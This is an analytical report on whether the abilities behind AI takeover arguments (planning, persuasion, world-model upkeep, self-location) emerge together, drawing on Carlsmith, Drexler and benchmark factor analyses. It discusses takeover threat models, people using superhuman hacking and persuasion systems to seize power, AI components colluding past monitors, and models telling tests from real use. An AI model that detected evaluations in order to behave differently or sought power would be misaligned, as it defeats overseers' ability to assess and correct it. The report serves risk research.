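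The abilities can still arrive together in the contingent world. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving quite generally as long as growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. Three of the four abilities have obvious buyers, because companies want systems that can run long projects, keep up with changing facts and sell things. Only part of the fourth, self-location, has a clear market. People will pay for an assistant that knows the date and its own limits, but hardly anyone would pay for one that can tell when its developer is testing it. The ability to detect testing would probably have to appear as a by-product, as both Carlsmith and Sahoo et al. expect.

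The distinction matters most when someone tries to hold an ability back. In a contingent world, a developer could get a less persuasive model by not training for persuasion, but in a deep world persuasion would improve along with everything else. We can't yet tell from theory which world is closer to the truth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 2026 post quoted by Turing Post, "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization".

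### What would count against a single premise

The abilities don't have to advance in exact step for a single premise about "advanced capability" to work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for rating each model with one number, but acknowledges that one model may be better than another at coding and worse at understanding images. With small differences like these, the four abilities could still reach dangerous levels at about the same time.

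A better test would use an unusual task that developers haven't trained for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on such a task follow general capability. If they don't, that would be strong evidence against the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which could make large gaps seem more common than they are.

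Epoch AI has since built a test that could serve this purpose. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and Epoch AI compares each model's score with the score predicted from its general capability. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that it saw little evidence of models learning from experience. The result is relevant to world-model maintenance, which requires continued learning. One shared weakness doesn't refute the case, since the ability might appear once models are more capable in general. But if general capability scores kept rising for several generations of models, and developers tried and failed to fix the weakness, that would be strong evidence that the abilities don't arrive together.

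Other observations would count against particular arguments. If researchers trained models to reason much better and found no improvement in self-location, the second step of *The Reasoning Trap* would look wrong. Carlsmith says he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems have no special advantage at the tasks people want done. He might learn this if companies automated most strategic work with systems that neither plan nor understand power. The view that danger depends on overall strategic skill is harder to test because it includes no prediction about timing. It would be hard to defend if an AI system with poor strategic skill took lasting control of important institutions through hacking alone.

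A gap between the abilities' arrival dates matters more for a near-term forecast than for a distant one. If persuasion reached its threshold two years after long-horizon planning, Carlsmith's forecast for 2070 would hardly change, but a forecast for the end of 2028 could be wrong.

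## The case that the abilities come apart

Arguments for existential risk from AI usually involve one system that learns, plans and acts for itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) instead expects a growing range of AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge, with limited resources and time. Together, the services might eventually do everything people want done, including developing new services. But no single service would need every ability, and a service would need to be an agent only if its task required one.

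### Competence without strategy

One of Drexler's main examples is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, since people write about all of them. That knowledge would include much of what Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires. But if its developers trained it only to translate accurately and cheaply, it would use the knowledge only to translate, not to make plans.

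Drexler thinks that optimising such a system harder for a bounded task makes it less likely to become a planner with wider ambitions, because a developer who optimises for quality and cost penalises effort spent on anything else. His argument is better evidence about propensity than about ability. For example, a translation system that had learned from history books how coups succeed might help to plan one if somebody retrained it.

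The example is also dated, since large language models now outperform many programs built for a single language task. People can still use a general model for a bounded job, but the same model can also write business plans and argue about politics. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists the trend towards very large models among the important questions he says little about.

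Drexler's account of learning has lasted better, and it bears on world-model maintenance. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can collect data from every car, retrain the software centrally and send out an update. A million cars driving continuously would collect a year of experience in about half a minute. The cars' knowledge would stay current even though no car could update itself. World-model maintenance would therefore show up in a test of the whole operation, including the manufacturer, but not in a test of a single car.

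Drexler also distinguishes giving good advice from persuading people. If a developer scores an AI financial adviser on how much money its clients make, the adviser can raise its score by pressuring them to accept its recommendations. Pressure doesn't help if the developer instead scores it on how accurately it predicts the result of each option. A system could therefore give superhuman advice without being unusually persuasive, although Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

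### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith begins his discussion of incentives with reasons to doubt that APS systems will perform most AI tasks. Many tasks, such as classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level of performance AI had reached in 2021. Specialised workers often have advantages over generalists. People might also avoid building strategically aware planners because such systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. He expects any APS systems to exist alongside many other kinds of AI, and thinks it's possible that APS systems "just won't be a very important part of the picture ...".

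He also saw a possible clue in the AI systems of the time, which mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Newer systems point the other way, at least for planning. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes "agentic" workflows as part of the direction AI has taken. Drexler interprets them as a way to organise work on particular tasks, without pursuing goals autonomously. But their spread suggests that customers want systems that can carry out tasks in several steps, as Carlsmith expected.

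A system could also be a strategically aware planner but be good at only one kind of work. Carlsmith imagines one that excels at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He thinks it would be much less dangerous than a general system and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that specialised systems can be very dangerous too, for example if they specialise in breaking into computers and copying themselves. So uneven abilities make a system safer only if it lacks an ability it would need to do harm.

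### Dividing an agent into parts

*Decomposing Agency*, by the forum user owencb (2024), was inspired by Drexler's work and gives a more general account of how abilities can separate. It divides an agent into four components: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. Someone making tea, for example, wants a cup, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and can work out that the next step is to go downstairs and switch it on. One person normally has all four, but people often get some of them from others.

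| Arrangement | What the helper supplies | What the other party supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Planning | Goals, awareness and action | A coach suggests what to do about a problem the client describes |
| Planning oracle | Planning and awareness | Goals and action | A doctor diagnoses an illness and prescribes treatment at home |
| Agentic tool | Action, with some planning and local awareness | Goals and the wider picture | An employee builds a website from a brief |
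| Autonomous agent | Everything except goals | Goals | An executor carries out a will |

These components don't match the four abilities exactly. Situational awareness, as owencb uses the term, covers both self-location and knowledge of the world. Persuasion would be one form of implementation capacity. Goals belong with propensity, since having a goal isn't an ability.

owencb thinks it should be easy to supply the part of situational awareness that concerns where a system's own components are. A developer could simply put the information in a file. That would cover only part of self-location, however. A file can't tell a system whether the next message comes from a customer or a tester unless whoever wrote the file already knew.

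Separating planning from goals looks possible in principle, because people often plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to break into a house. But owencb accepts that it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, and makes no strong claim about how easy or useful any of these designs would be.

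A commenter on the post replied that situational awareness is tied to both goals and the capacity to act, because what a system needs to notice depends on what it is trying to do, and capable systems make plans to find out more. A detective who couldn't visit the scene or question anyone would soon have a poor picture of the crime, however well she reasoned. The commenter thought the components could sit in different subsystems, but expected parts developed separately to work less well together than parts developed together, and cited bureaucracies as evidence.

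This objection is about efficiency, so it doesn't show that the abilities are inseparable in principle. It is stronger for some pairs of abilities than for others. A system that can't plan an investigation will struggle to keep its world model accurate, but the objection gives little reason to expect a good investigator to be persuasive.

### Training for one ability at a time

Whether the abilities arrive separately depends partly on how developers produce them. Drexler points out that even with a fully general learning algorithm, learning a particular skill would still take time, data and computing power. If developers have to buy training data and practice environments for each domain, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, the abilities should arrive in an order that depends on cost and demand.

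Scoring a model's attempts takes far more time and effort for some abilities than for others. A computer can often check in seconds whether a program works, so a developer can give a model millions of coding problems and score every attempt. To find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind for good, the developer has to recruit a person and ask again weeks later. A real six-month project takes six months to produce one result. These differences suggest that models will become skilled at short technical tasks well before they can persuade people lastingly or run long projects.

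The argument is weaker if training in one domain improves performance in others. Practice at fixing software might teach a model to notice mistakes in any kind of plan. The billions of pages of human writing used to train a model already include many attempts to persuade. Developers can also reduce costs by using simulated projects, or by having one AI model judge another's arguments. Separate purchases are therefore a reason to expect gaps between the abilities, but a forecaster can't infer from them whether a gap will be six months or ten years.

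### People as the missing part

Suppose the gap is long, and for several years AI systems are superhuman hackers and persuaders but can't carry out a long plan. People might still be able to use them to take over during those years by doing the planning themselves. Officers at an intelligence agency, for example, could choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and change the plan as events unfolded. The AI system would only have to break into the computers and win over the officials they chose.

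This possibility fits Carlsmith's three properties closely. Only advanced capability has to exceed the best humans, so a competent government can supply the planning and strategic awareness the AI system lacks. Self-location matters even less, because the officers know the operation is real, and the system doesn't have to deceive them.

Carlsmith thinks it is easier to limit the harm from AI systems that don't seek power, because they have only the power people have given them and won't fight to keep it. This reassurance doesn't apply when people use such a system to seize power, because those people will try to get more and will resist anyone who tries to stop them. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services, though he adds that the same services could help others detect and defend against them.

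People are slow, however. If 10,000 copies of a system each needed one ten-minute decision a day, those decisions would occupy more than 200 people working eight-hour days. Each extra conspirator might confess, and their messages and payments leave evidence for investigators. Human planners also won't be enough if taking over the world requires better planning than any human organisation can manage. And a human ruler will eventually die, so the loss of power would be less clearly permanent, although AI could help a regime outlast its founder.

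Despite these limits, the argument shows that separability alone doesn't make AI safe. If long-horizon planning arrives late, Carlsmith's scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways their designers didn't intend, becomes less likely in the near term. But the risk that people will deliberately use AI to seize power falls much less. A forecaster who gives one figure for "AI takeover" should specify whether it includes both risks.

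### Assembling the parts

The main reply to the case for separation is that other AI systems can fill the gaps too. Carlsmith notes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting as a general agent, as in his example of an automated chief executive. Customers may also prefer one AI assistant to a dozen specialists, just as most people prefer carrying only a phone to carrying a separate, better camera as well.

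Drexler accepts much of this. He expects some services to coordinate others, and he sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, systems made of several AI components have since become dominant.

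He answers that people can arrange the parts safely. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a design in which competing models propose plans and criticise one another's. Humans choose a plan with advice from AI systems, and specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets while others monitor the results. He thinks opposing roles, different training and limited ways to communicate would make it hard for the components to conspire.

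Such a design could work and still lose out to a less careful one. Carlsmith suggests that as AI systems get faster, the humans in the process may slow them down, which creates pressure to remove the humans. Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as those made during a battle. Strategic decisions usually leave time for thought, and he expects senior leaders to keep making them. That seems plausible for most large organisations, but a single reckless one could assemble a dangerous system. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also lists the question of when people would want agents anyway as one that Drexler leaves largely open.

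Separate forecasts can still be useful despite the reply from assembly, but they should cover the best available system, including any combination of models and tools. An assembled system can have an ability that none of its parts has, as with the automated chief executive's planning. The same might be true of persuasion, if one model wrote a thousand versions of a message and another picked the version most likely to work on a particular reader. Tests of individual models could therefore make an ability look years away when a competent engineer could already build a system that has it from existing parts.

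### Results that would weaken the case

Researchers could test the economic argument by training a model further on coding alone and measuring its other abilities before and after. If persuasion and self-location improved about as much as coding, developers would evidently not need to pay to develop each ability separately. A developer might also try to hold one ability back. If every attempt either failed or weakened the other three just as much, the abilities would be much harder to separate than owencb's examples suggest.

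Drexler's expectations about demand are easier to check because they concern what organisations do. They would look wrong if companies and governments routinely gave AI systems open-ended goals and let them make strategic decisions alone, even when there was time to ask a person.

The argument that people can supply the missing abilities would be weaker if many governments and criminal groups had superhuman hacking and persuasion systems for years and none gained much lasting power from them. That might mean human planning isn't good enough for a takeover, or that AI had strengthened the defenders just as much.

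## What benchmark scores show about a single general ability

Developers test each new AI model on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. These scores are the largest body of evidence on whether models gain different abilities together. If performance on every task depended on one general ability, a model that did well on one benchmark would do well on most others. Several research groups have looked for this pattern using methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, and most have found it. But the pattern has several possible causes, and the benchmarks rarely test the abilities that matter most for the capability premise.

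### Reducing several tests to one number

Suppose five models take three tests, and the average score on each test is 50.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Researchers first calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. For mathematics and coding, subtracting 50 from every score, multiplying each model's two results and adding up the products gives 700. Dividing that by 1,000, the sum of the squared results on either test, gives a correlation of 0.7. The other two pairs have the same correlation.

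The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted combination of the tests that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. Here it gives every test the same weight, so it amounts to the average in the last column. The total variation is 3,000, found by subtracting 50 from all fifteen scores, squaring the results and adding them up. Replacing each model's three scores with their average and repeating the calculation gives 2,400, so the first component explains 80% of the variation. Smaller components account for the rest, including the differences between A, B and C, which have the same average but different strengths.

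Factor analysis instead treats each score as the sum of two parts. One part comes from an ability the tests share, called a factor, and the other is specific to the test and includes luck. A test's loading measures how strongly it is linked to the factor. If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. All the correlations here are 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variation on each test. PCA gives a higher figure for the same table because a component also includes some of the variation specific to individual tests.

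The number of tests matters too. If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. With *r* = 0.7, that is 80% for three tests but about 72% for twenty. Even if the tests were completely unrelated, the first component would explain a third of the variation with three tests and a twentieth with twenty.

To decide which components are real, researchers often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between the tests, and run the analysis again. After thousands of shuffles, they keep a component from the original data only if it is larger than almost all the corresponding components from the shuffled data. With few models, chance can produce a large component, so a component from the original data has to be very large to pass.

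### How strong the general factor is

Early analyses disagreed about how many factors explain benchmark scores. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) recount in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that it explained 66% of the variation, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos report 85%. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than skill at solving unfamiliar problems.

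More recent data also point to one large dimension. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks ranked the models tested on them, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, the gap between the two medians would probably be much bigger.

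*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

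When Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind its general capability index, the first component explained only about half the variation. The first component usually explains less when an analysis includes more kinds of test, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the higher figures. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could have raised or lowered that share.

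Zeng and Papailiopoulos had the same problem on a larger scale. They collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. When they hid some scores and tried to predict them from the rest, two dimensions gave the best predictions. They also extracted smaller tables with no missing scores, in which the first component alone explained between 78% and 90% of the variation. However, these tables were very small, and the one with the most benchmarks, 13, covered only six models.

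The second dimension is harder to interpret, and in Epoch AI's analysis it was only borderline significant. Models high on this dimension did relatively well at agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office tasks, and relatively badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Claude models also took four of the top five places on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second dimension, but that dimension contrasted coding and long documents with web research and competition mathematics. Claude models are therefore unusual in both analyses, though for partly different abilities. This is some evidence that developers' training choices matter as well as a model's general level of ability.

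Creativity tests have a strong common factor too. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models and six creative domains, one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. It still explained 76.8% after the researchers removed the part that fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, could predict. The creativity scores therefore share something besides reasoning. It might be a separate creative ability, or it might be the effect of larger or newer models doing better at everything.

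Scores on at least one test don't seem to follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, solved about 49% of the puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 28%. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result may also reflect how well the models interpret images more than how well they reason, since the leading models did much better on text versions of the tests.

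### Correlation that comes from progress over time

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can create a strong correlation between two tests, even if they measure unrelated abilities.

Suppose three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 on both of two tests. Within each generation, individual models typically score 5 points above or below the average, and a model's deviation on one test reveals nothing about its deviation on the other. The generation averages differ from the overall average of 50 by −30, 0 and 30. The mean of their squares is 600, and this is variation that the two tests share. The individual deviations add 5² = 25 to the variation on each test, but the tests don't share it. The correlation across all the models is therefore

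*r* = 600 / (600 + 25) = 600 / 625 = 0.96.

Within any one generation, the correlation is zero.

Now suppose models in the same generation differ in overall strength, typically by 5 points on both tests at once, in addition to the unrelated deviations. Comparing models within a generation would reveal this difference clearly, but comparing all the models together would not.

| Differences within a generation | Correlation within a generation | Correlation across all models |
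|---|---|---|
| Unrelated on the two tests | 0 | 600/625 = 0.96 |
| Half shared, half unrelated | 25/50 = 0.5 | 625/650 = 0.96 |

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two models the same way. One of its benchmarks for long stories covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

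Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. But the deviations from the lines were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, and the first component explained 77% of their variation, compared with 90% before the correction. Time accounts for some of the general factor in these data, but far from all of it.

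Even among models released in the same month, a correlation between benchmark scores need not reflect one underlying ability. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and some companies have much more money than others. These differences could raise or lower all of a model's scores together.

Subtracting the trend across generations can also remove too much. If general ability improved from one generation to the next and raised every score, the subtraction would remove the best evidence for it. Comparing models within a generation can show whether a model that is unusually good at one thing is also unusually good at another, but not why the whole field improved.

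Krakauer also grouped the models by period and ran a separate PCA for each group, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
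| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that they created a second dimension, separating skill at long searches for an answer from breadth of recall. But the fall to 64% comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and he acknowledges that the second dimension only describes those models for now.

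His evidence for an earlier decline is somewhat better. On five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. He attributes the fall to developers specialising and adopting different designs. Another explanation is that some tests had become too easy. When most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely due to luck, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are still as closely related. Neither period had a second component large enough to pass parallel analysis.

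Krakauer also argues that general ability conceals trade-offs between skills, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the first component, with an average of −0.24. But removing the first component tends to produce negative correlations even when skills don't trade off. In the table of five models, A scores 10 points below its own average in mathematics and 10 points above it in knowledge. Deviations from an average must add up to zero, so a model that scores above its average on one test must score below it on another. For five tests with about equal weights, as Krakauer's had, this arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

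Some of his individual correlations are too large for this explanation. After the correction, competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and graduate science at −0.80. This suggests that some skills go together more closely than others. But not all the pairings were stable. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 within the second period to 0.13 within the third.

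### Model size as the common cause

A model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), can create a general factor in the same way as its release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size created the general factor that earlier researchers found. If a measure of general ability mainly reflects model size, its construct validity is doubtful.

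Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of difficult puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between the groups was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which treats size as an influence on each ability. It also uses an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because scores flatten out near the maximum and near the level of random guessing. In this model, the largest factor accounted for 41% of the explained variation, and the next two for 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was an artifact of model size.

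His results don't support that conclusion very well. When he kept the S-shaped relationship but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The S-shaped relationship therefore split the dominant factor. His method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general ability could still lie behind all three. The full model predicted scores on puzzles it hadn't used with lower average error than a PCA-based method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

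Kearns found that the three factors appear at different model sizes, so abilities can all increase with size and still emerge at different points. The smallest models could do simple counting and read simple formulas, larger ones became better at recognising sarcasm and judging causes, and mainly the largest could keep track of objects as people swapped them.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard, using six benchmarks. They compared several structures and favoured one with a general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark. They call the general factor "real and stable", which contradicts Kearns, but they agree that it is closely related to model size. In their estimates, making a model ten times larger raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to a knowledge test by 0.52. It changed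 the other five specific factors by no more than 0.13.

Training after the initial stage had quite different effects. Training models to follow instructions was associated with a large rise in the factor specific to instruction-following and a fall in the factor specific to a test of flexible reasoning, though the estimate of the fall was less reliable. So one kind of training can improve one ability while weakening another, even when a general factor explains much of the variation. Many of the 4,000 models in the sample were modified copies of a small number of originals, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independently developed models would.

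For a forecaster, it may not matter whether the common cause is a general ability or model size. Older children usually read and do arithmetic better than younger ones, so someone who knows a child's age can make a reasonable guess about both skills, even though age isn't an ability. Likewise, if larger models are better at everything, the four abilities could all improve as developers build larger models. A forecast based on size becomes less reliable when progress comes from training aimed at particular tasks.

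### Adding people to the comparison

Because AI models resemble one another in many ways, their abilities may look more closely connected than they have to be. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

In 2026 researchers extended Epoch AI's index to include groups of people, from average members of the public to committees of experts. They replaced its single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. They estimated that by the end of August the best models had passed every human group on the scientific scale, had just reached the level of skilled non-experts in agentic work, and were still below experts on abstract puzzles. So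 models can reach human level on different skills at very different times, even if their scores on all of them rise together.

The choice of four scales depends partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis at first split between two sets of scales. To get consistent scales, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill, and that each new model in a series tends to improve on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs gave noticeably different positions for the human groups.

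### The abilities that benchmarks leave out

Two abilities can be highly correlated and still reach their thresholds at different times. Suppose three generations of models score 20, 50 and 80 on a planning test, and 2, 5 and 8 on a persuasion test. The correlation is exactly 1. But if the threshold is 50 on both tests, planning reaches it in the second generation, while persuasion is still far below it in the third. That difference in timing is enough to treat them as separate abilities when splitting the capability premise.

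A benchmark may not have a meaningful scale, which would make it hard to estimate the remaining distance from its scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that scores may show which model is better without showing how much better it is. A rise from 40 to 50 could reflect a small or an enormous improvement in the underlying ability, depending on how hard the questions are.

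The choice of benchmarks is an even bigger limitation. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, factor analyses of AI models have used sets of tests too narrow to represent the full range of cognitive tasks. The scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are mostly for mathematics, coding, knowledge and agentic work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI says it would like to add more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. The table compares the four abilities with the closest tests in these analyses.

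| Ability | Closest tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-location | None of the ten in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis | Telling a test from real use |
| Long-horizon planning | Agentic computer tasks and simulated office work | Projects that take weeks or months |
| World-model maintenance | Questions about long documents; puzzles about swapped objects | Following changes in the real world |
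| Persuasion | Ratings of which model's answers people prefer | Lasting changes in what people believe or do |

Long-horizon planning has the best coverage, and the evidence for a single dimension looks weakest there. Several agentic benchmarks have their largest weights on Epoch AI's second component, and none of them is among the tests with the largest weights on the first. Planning may therefore be partly separate from general ability. But the second component was only borderline significant, and gaps in the data may explain some of the pattern.

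Adding one persuasion test to the usual benchmarks wouldn't settle whether persuasion is a separate ability either. Suppose ten tests have a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. The first component explains 73% of the variation. Now replace one of them with a persuasion test whose scores are uncorrelated with the other nine. The first component still explains 66%. Parallel analysis would probably not find a second factor, because no other test correlates with the persuasion test. A researcher could therefore report a strong general factor even though persuasion was independent of everything else. To detect this, researchers would need several persuasion tests, and they would have to check whether those tests correlated more strongly with one another than with the rest.

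## Self-location: whether knowing one's own situation tracks general ability

The usual benchmarks barely cover self-location, but researchers have built separate tests for it since 2024. If results on those tests closely track general ability, a forecaster can use a general index to predict when models will develop self-location, without forecasting it separately.

Self-location has parts that may not improve together. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines situational awareness as knowing facts about oneself, inferring one's situation and acting on that knowledge. A passenger who wakes up on a train knows her name and destination, but she has to look out of the window to find out which station the train has reached, and she might still fail to get off. Acting involves propensity as well as ability, since a passenger who stays in her seat may have decided to travel further.

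### Facts about oneself

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the first broad test, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the main kinds of task, which this report groups by the part of self-location they test. The example about persuasion comes from the dataset, and the others are illustrations.

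| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | Reporting details of one's training and limits | Could you persuade someone more easily with thoughtful replies or with your good looks? |
| Facts about oneself | Recognising one's own writing | Which of these two passages did you write? |
| Present circumstances | Identifying the context of a text | Does this message come from a test or from a user? |
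| Acting on both | Following instructions that depend on self-knowledge | Reply in French if you are a language model, and in German if you are a person. |

Training on a wide range of text doesn't help much with some of these questions. Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so that text can't include facts such as the model's parameter count. The developer has to supply such facts, either in training or in the instructions that open a conversation. According to *AI Awareness* (2025), even strong models of the time, such as Claude 3 Opus, scored only about two-thirds of the maximum on SAD's questions about the model itself.

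Scores on SAD correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness in particular. But a moderate correlation of, say, 0.6 would mean that MMLU scores accounted for only 36% of the variation in SAD scores, and some of that could come from newer models being better at both.

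Results on newer models are similar. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mental functions in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and included three tasks adapted from SAD. Total scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to score higher. The researchers nevertheless conclude that awareness is a distinct capability and that progress in reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it.

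One of their arguments is that an overall score hides important gaps, because models differ more on each of the test's four dimensions (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than they do overall (6.5). However, an average usually varies less than the scores that go into it. These figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between the dimensions, so models that score well on one tend to score well on the others.

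Their comparison with 36 people is better evidence that models are better at some parts of self-location than others. The median model beat people only at judging whether it was in testing, training or real use. Most models were much worse than people at the tasks grouped under self-awareness, which include knowing which questions one can answer. Few researchers test that kind of self-knowledge. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that few covered models' claims about their own capabilities.

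### Telling a test from real use

The most important part of self-location for the takeover argument is the ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 publicly downloadable models from seven families.

They first asked each model to sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The human figures come from an earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who assembled the transcripts.

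| Detector | AUROC | Transcripts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.819 | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B, the best open model | 0.714 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.644 | 61% |

Of the 37 open models, 24 did better than chance. Nayan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Within a family, instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07. But the size effect adds up to about 0.13 between the smallest models (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion), which is within the range of the tuning effect.

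The Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning at length first, and the choice made almost no difference, changing AUROC by less than 0.015 in every case. This is some evidence against the argument by Sahoo and colleagues that better reasoning produces situational awareness, although giving a model time to reason is different from training it to reason better.

### When format no longer gives the answer away

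Many tests for AI models are multiple-choice questions in stiff, formal language, while real users tend to write casually. A model could therefore score well by recognising the format, without understanding anything about its situation. To check this, Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that combines each format with each purpose.

| Format | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark style | An examiner asks a multiple-choice question | A student pastes in multiple-choice homework |
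| Casual style | A tester writes a chatty request | Someone asks for dinner ideas |

A detector that labels everything in benchmark style as a test classifies the examiner and the dinner ideas correctly but misclassifies the student and the chatty tester. Most collections contain few cases like the last two, so the detector scores very well. If all four kinds were equally common, it would be right half the time.

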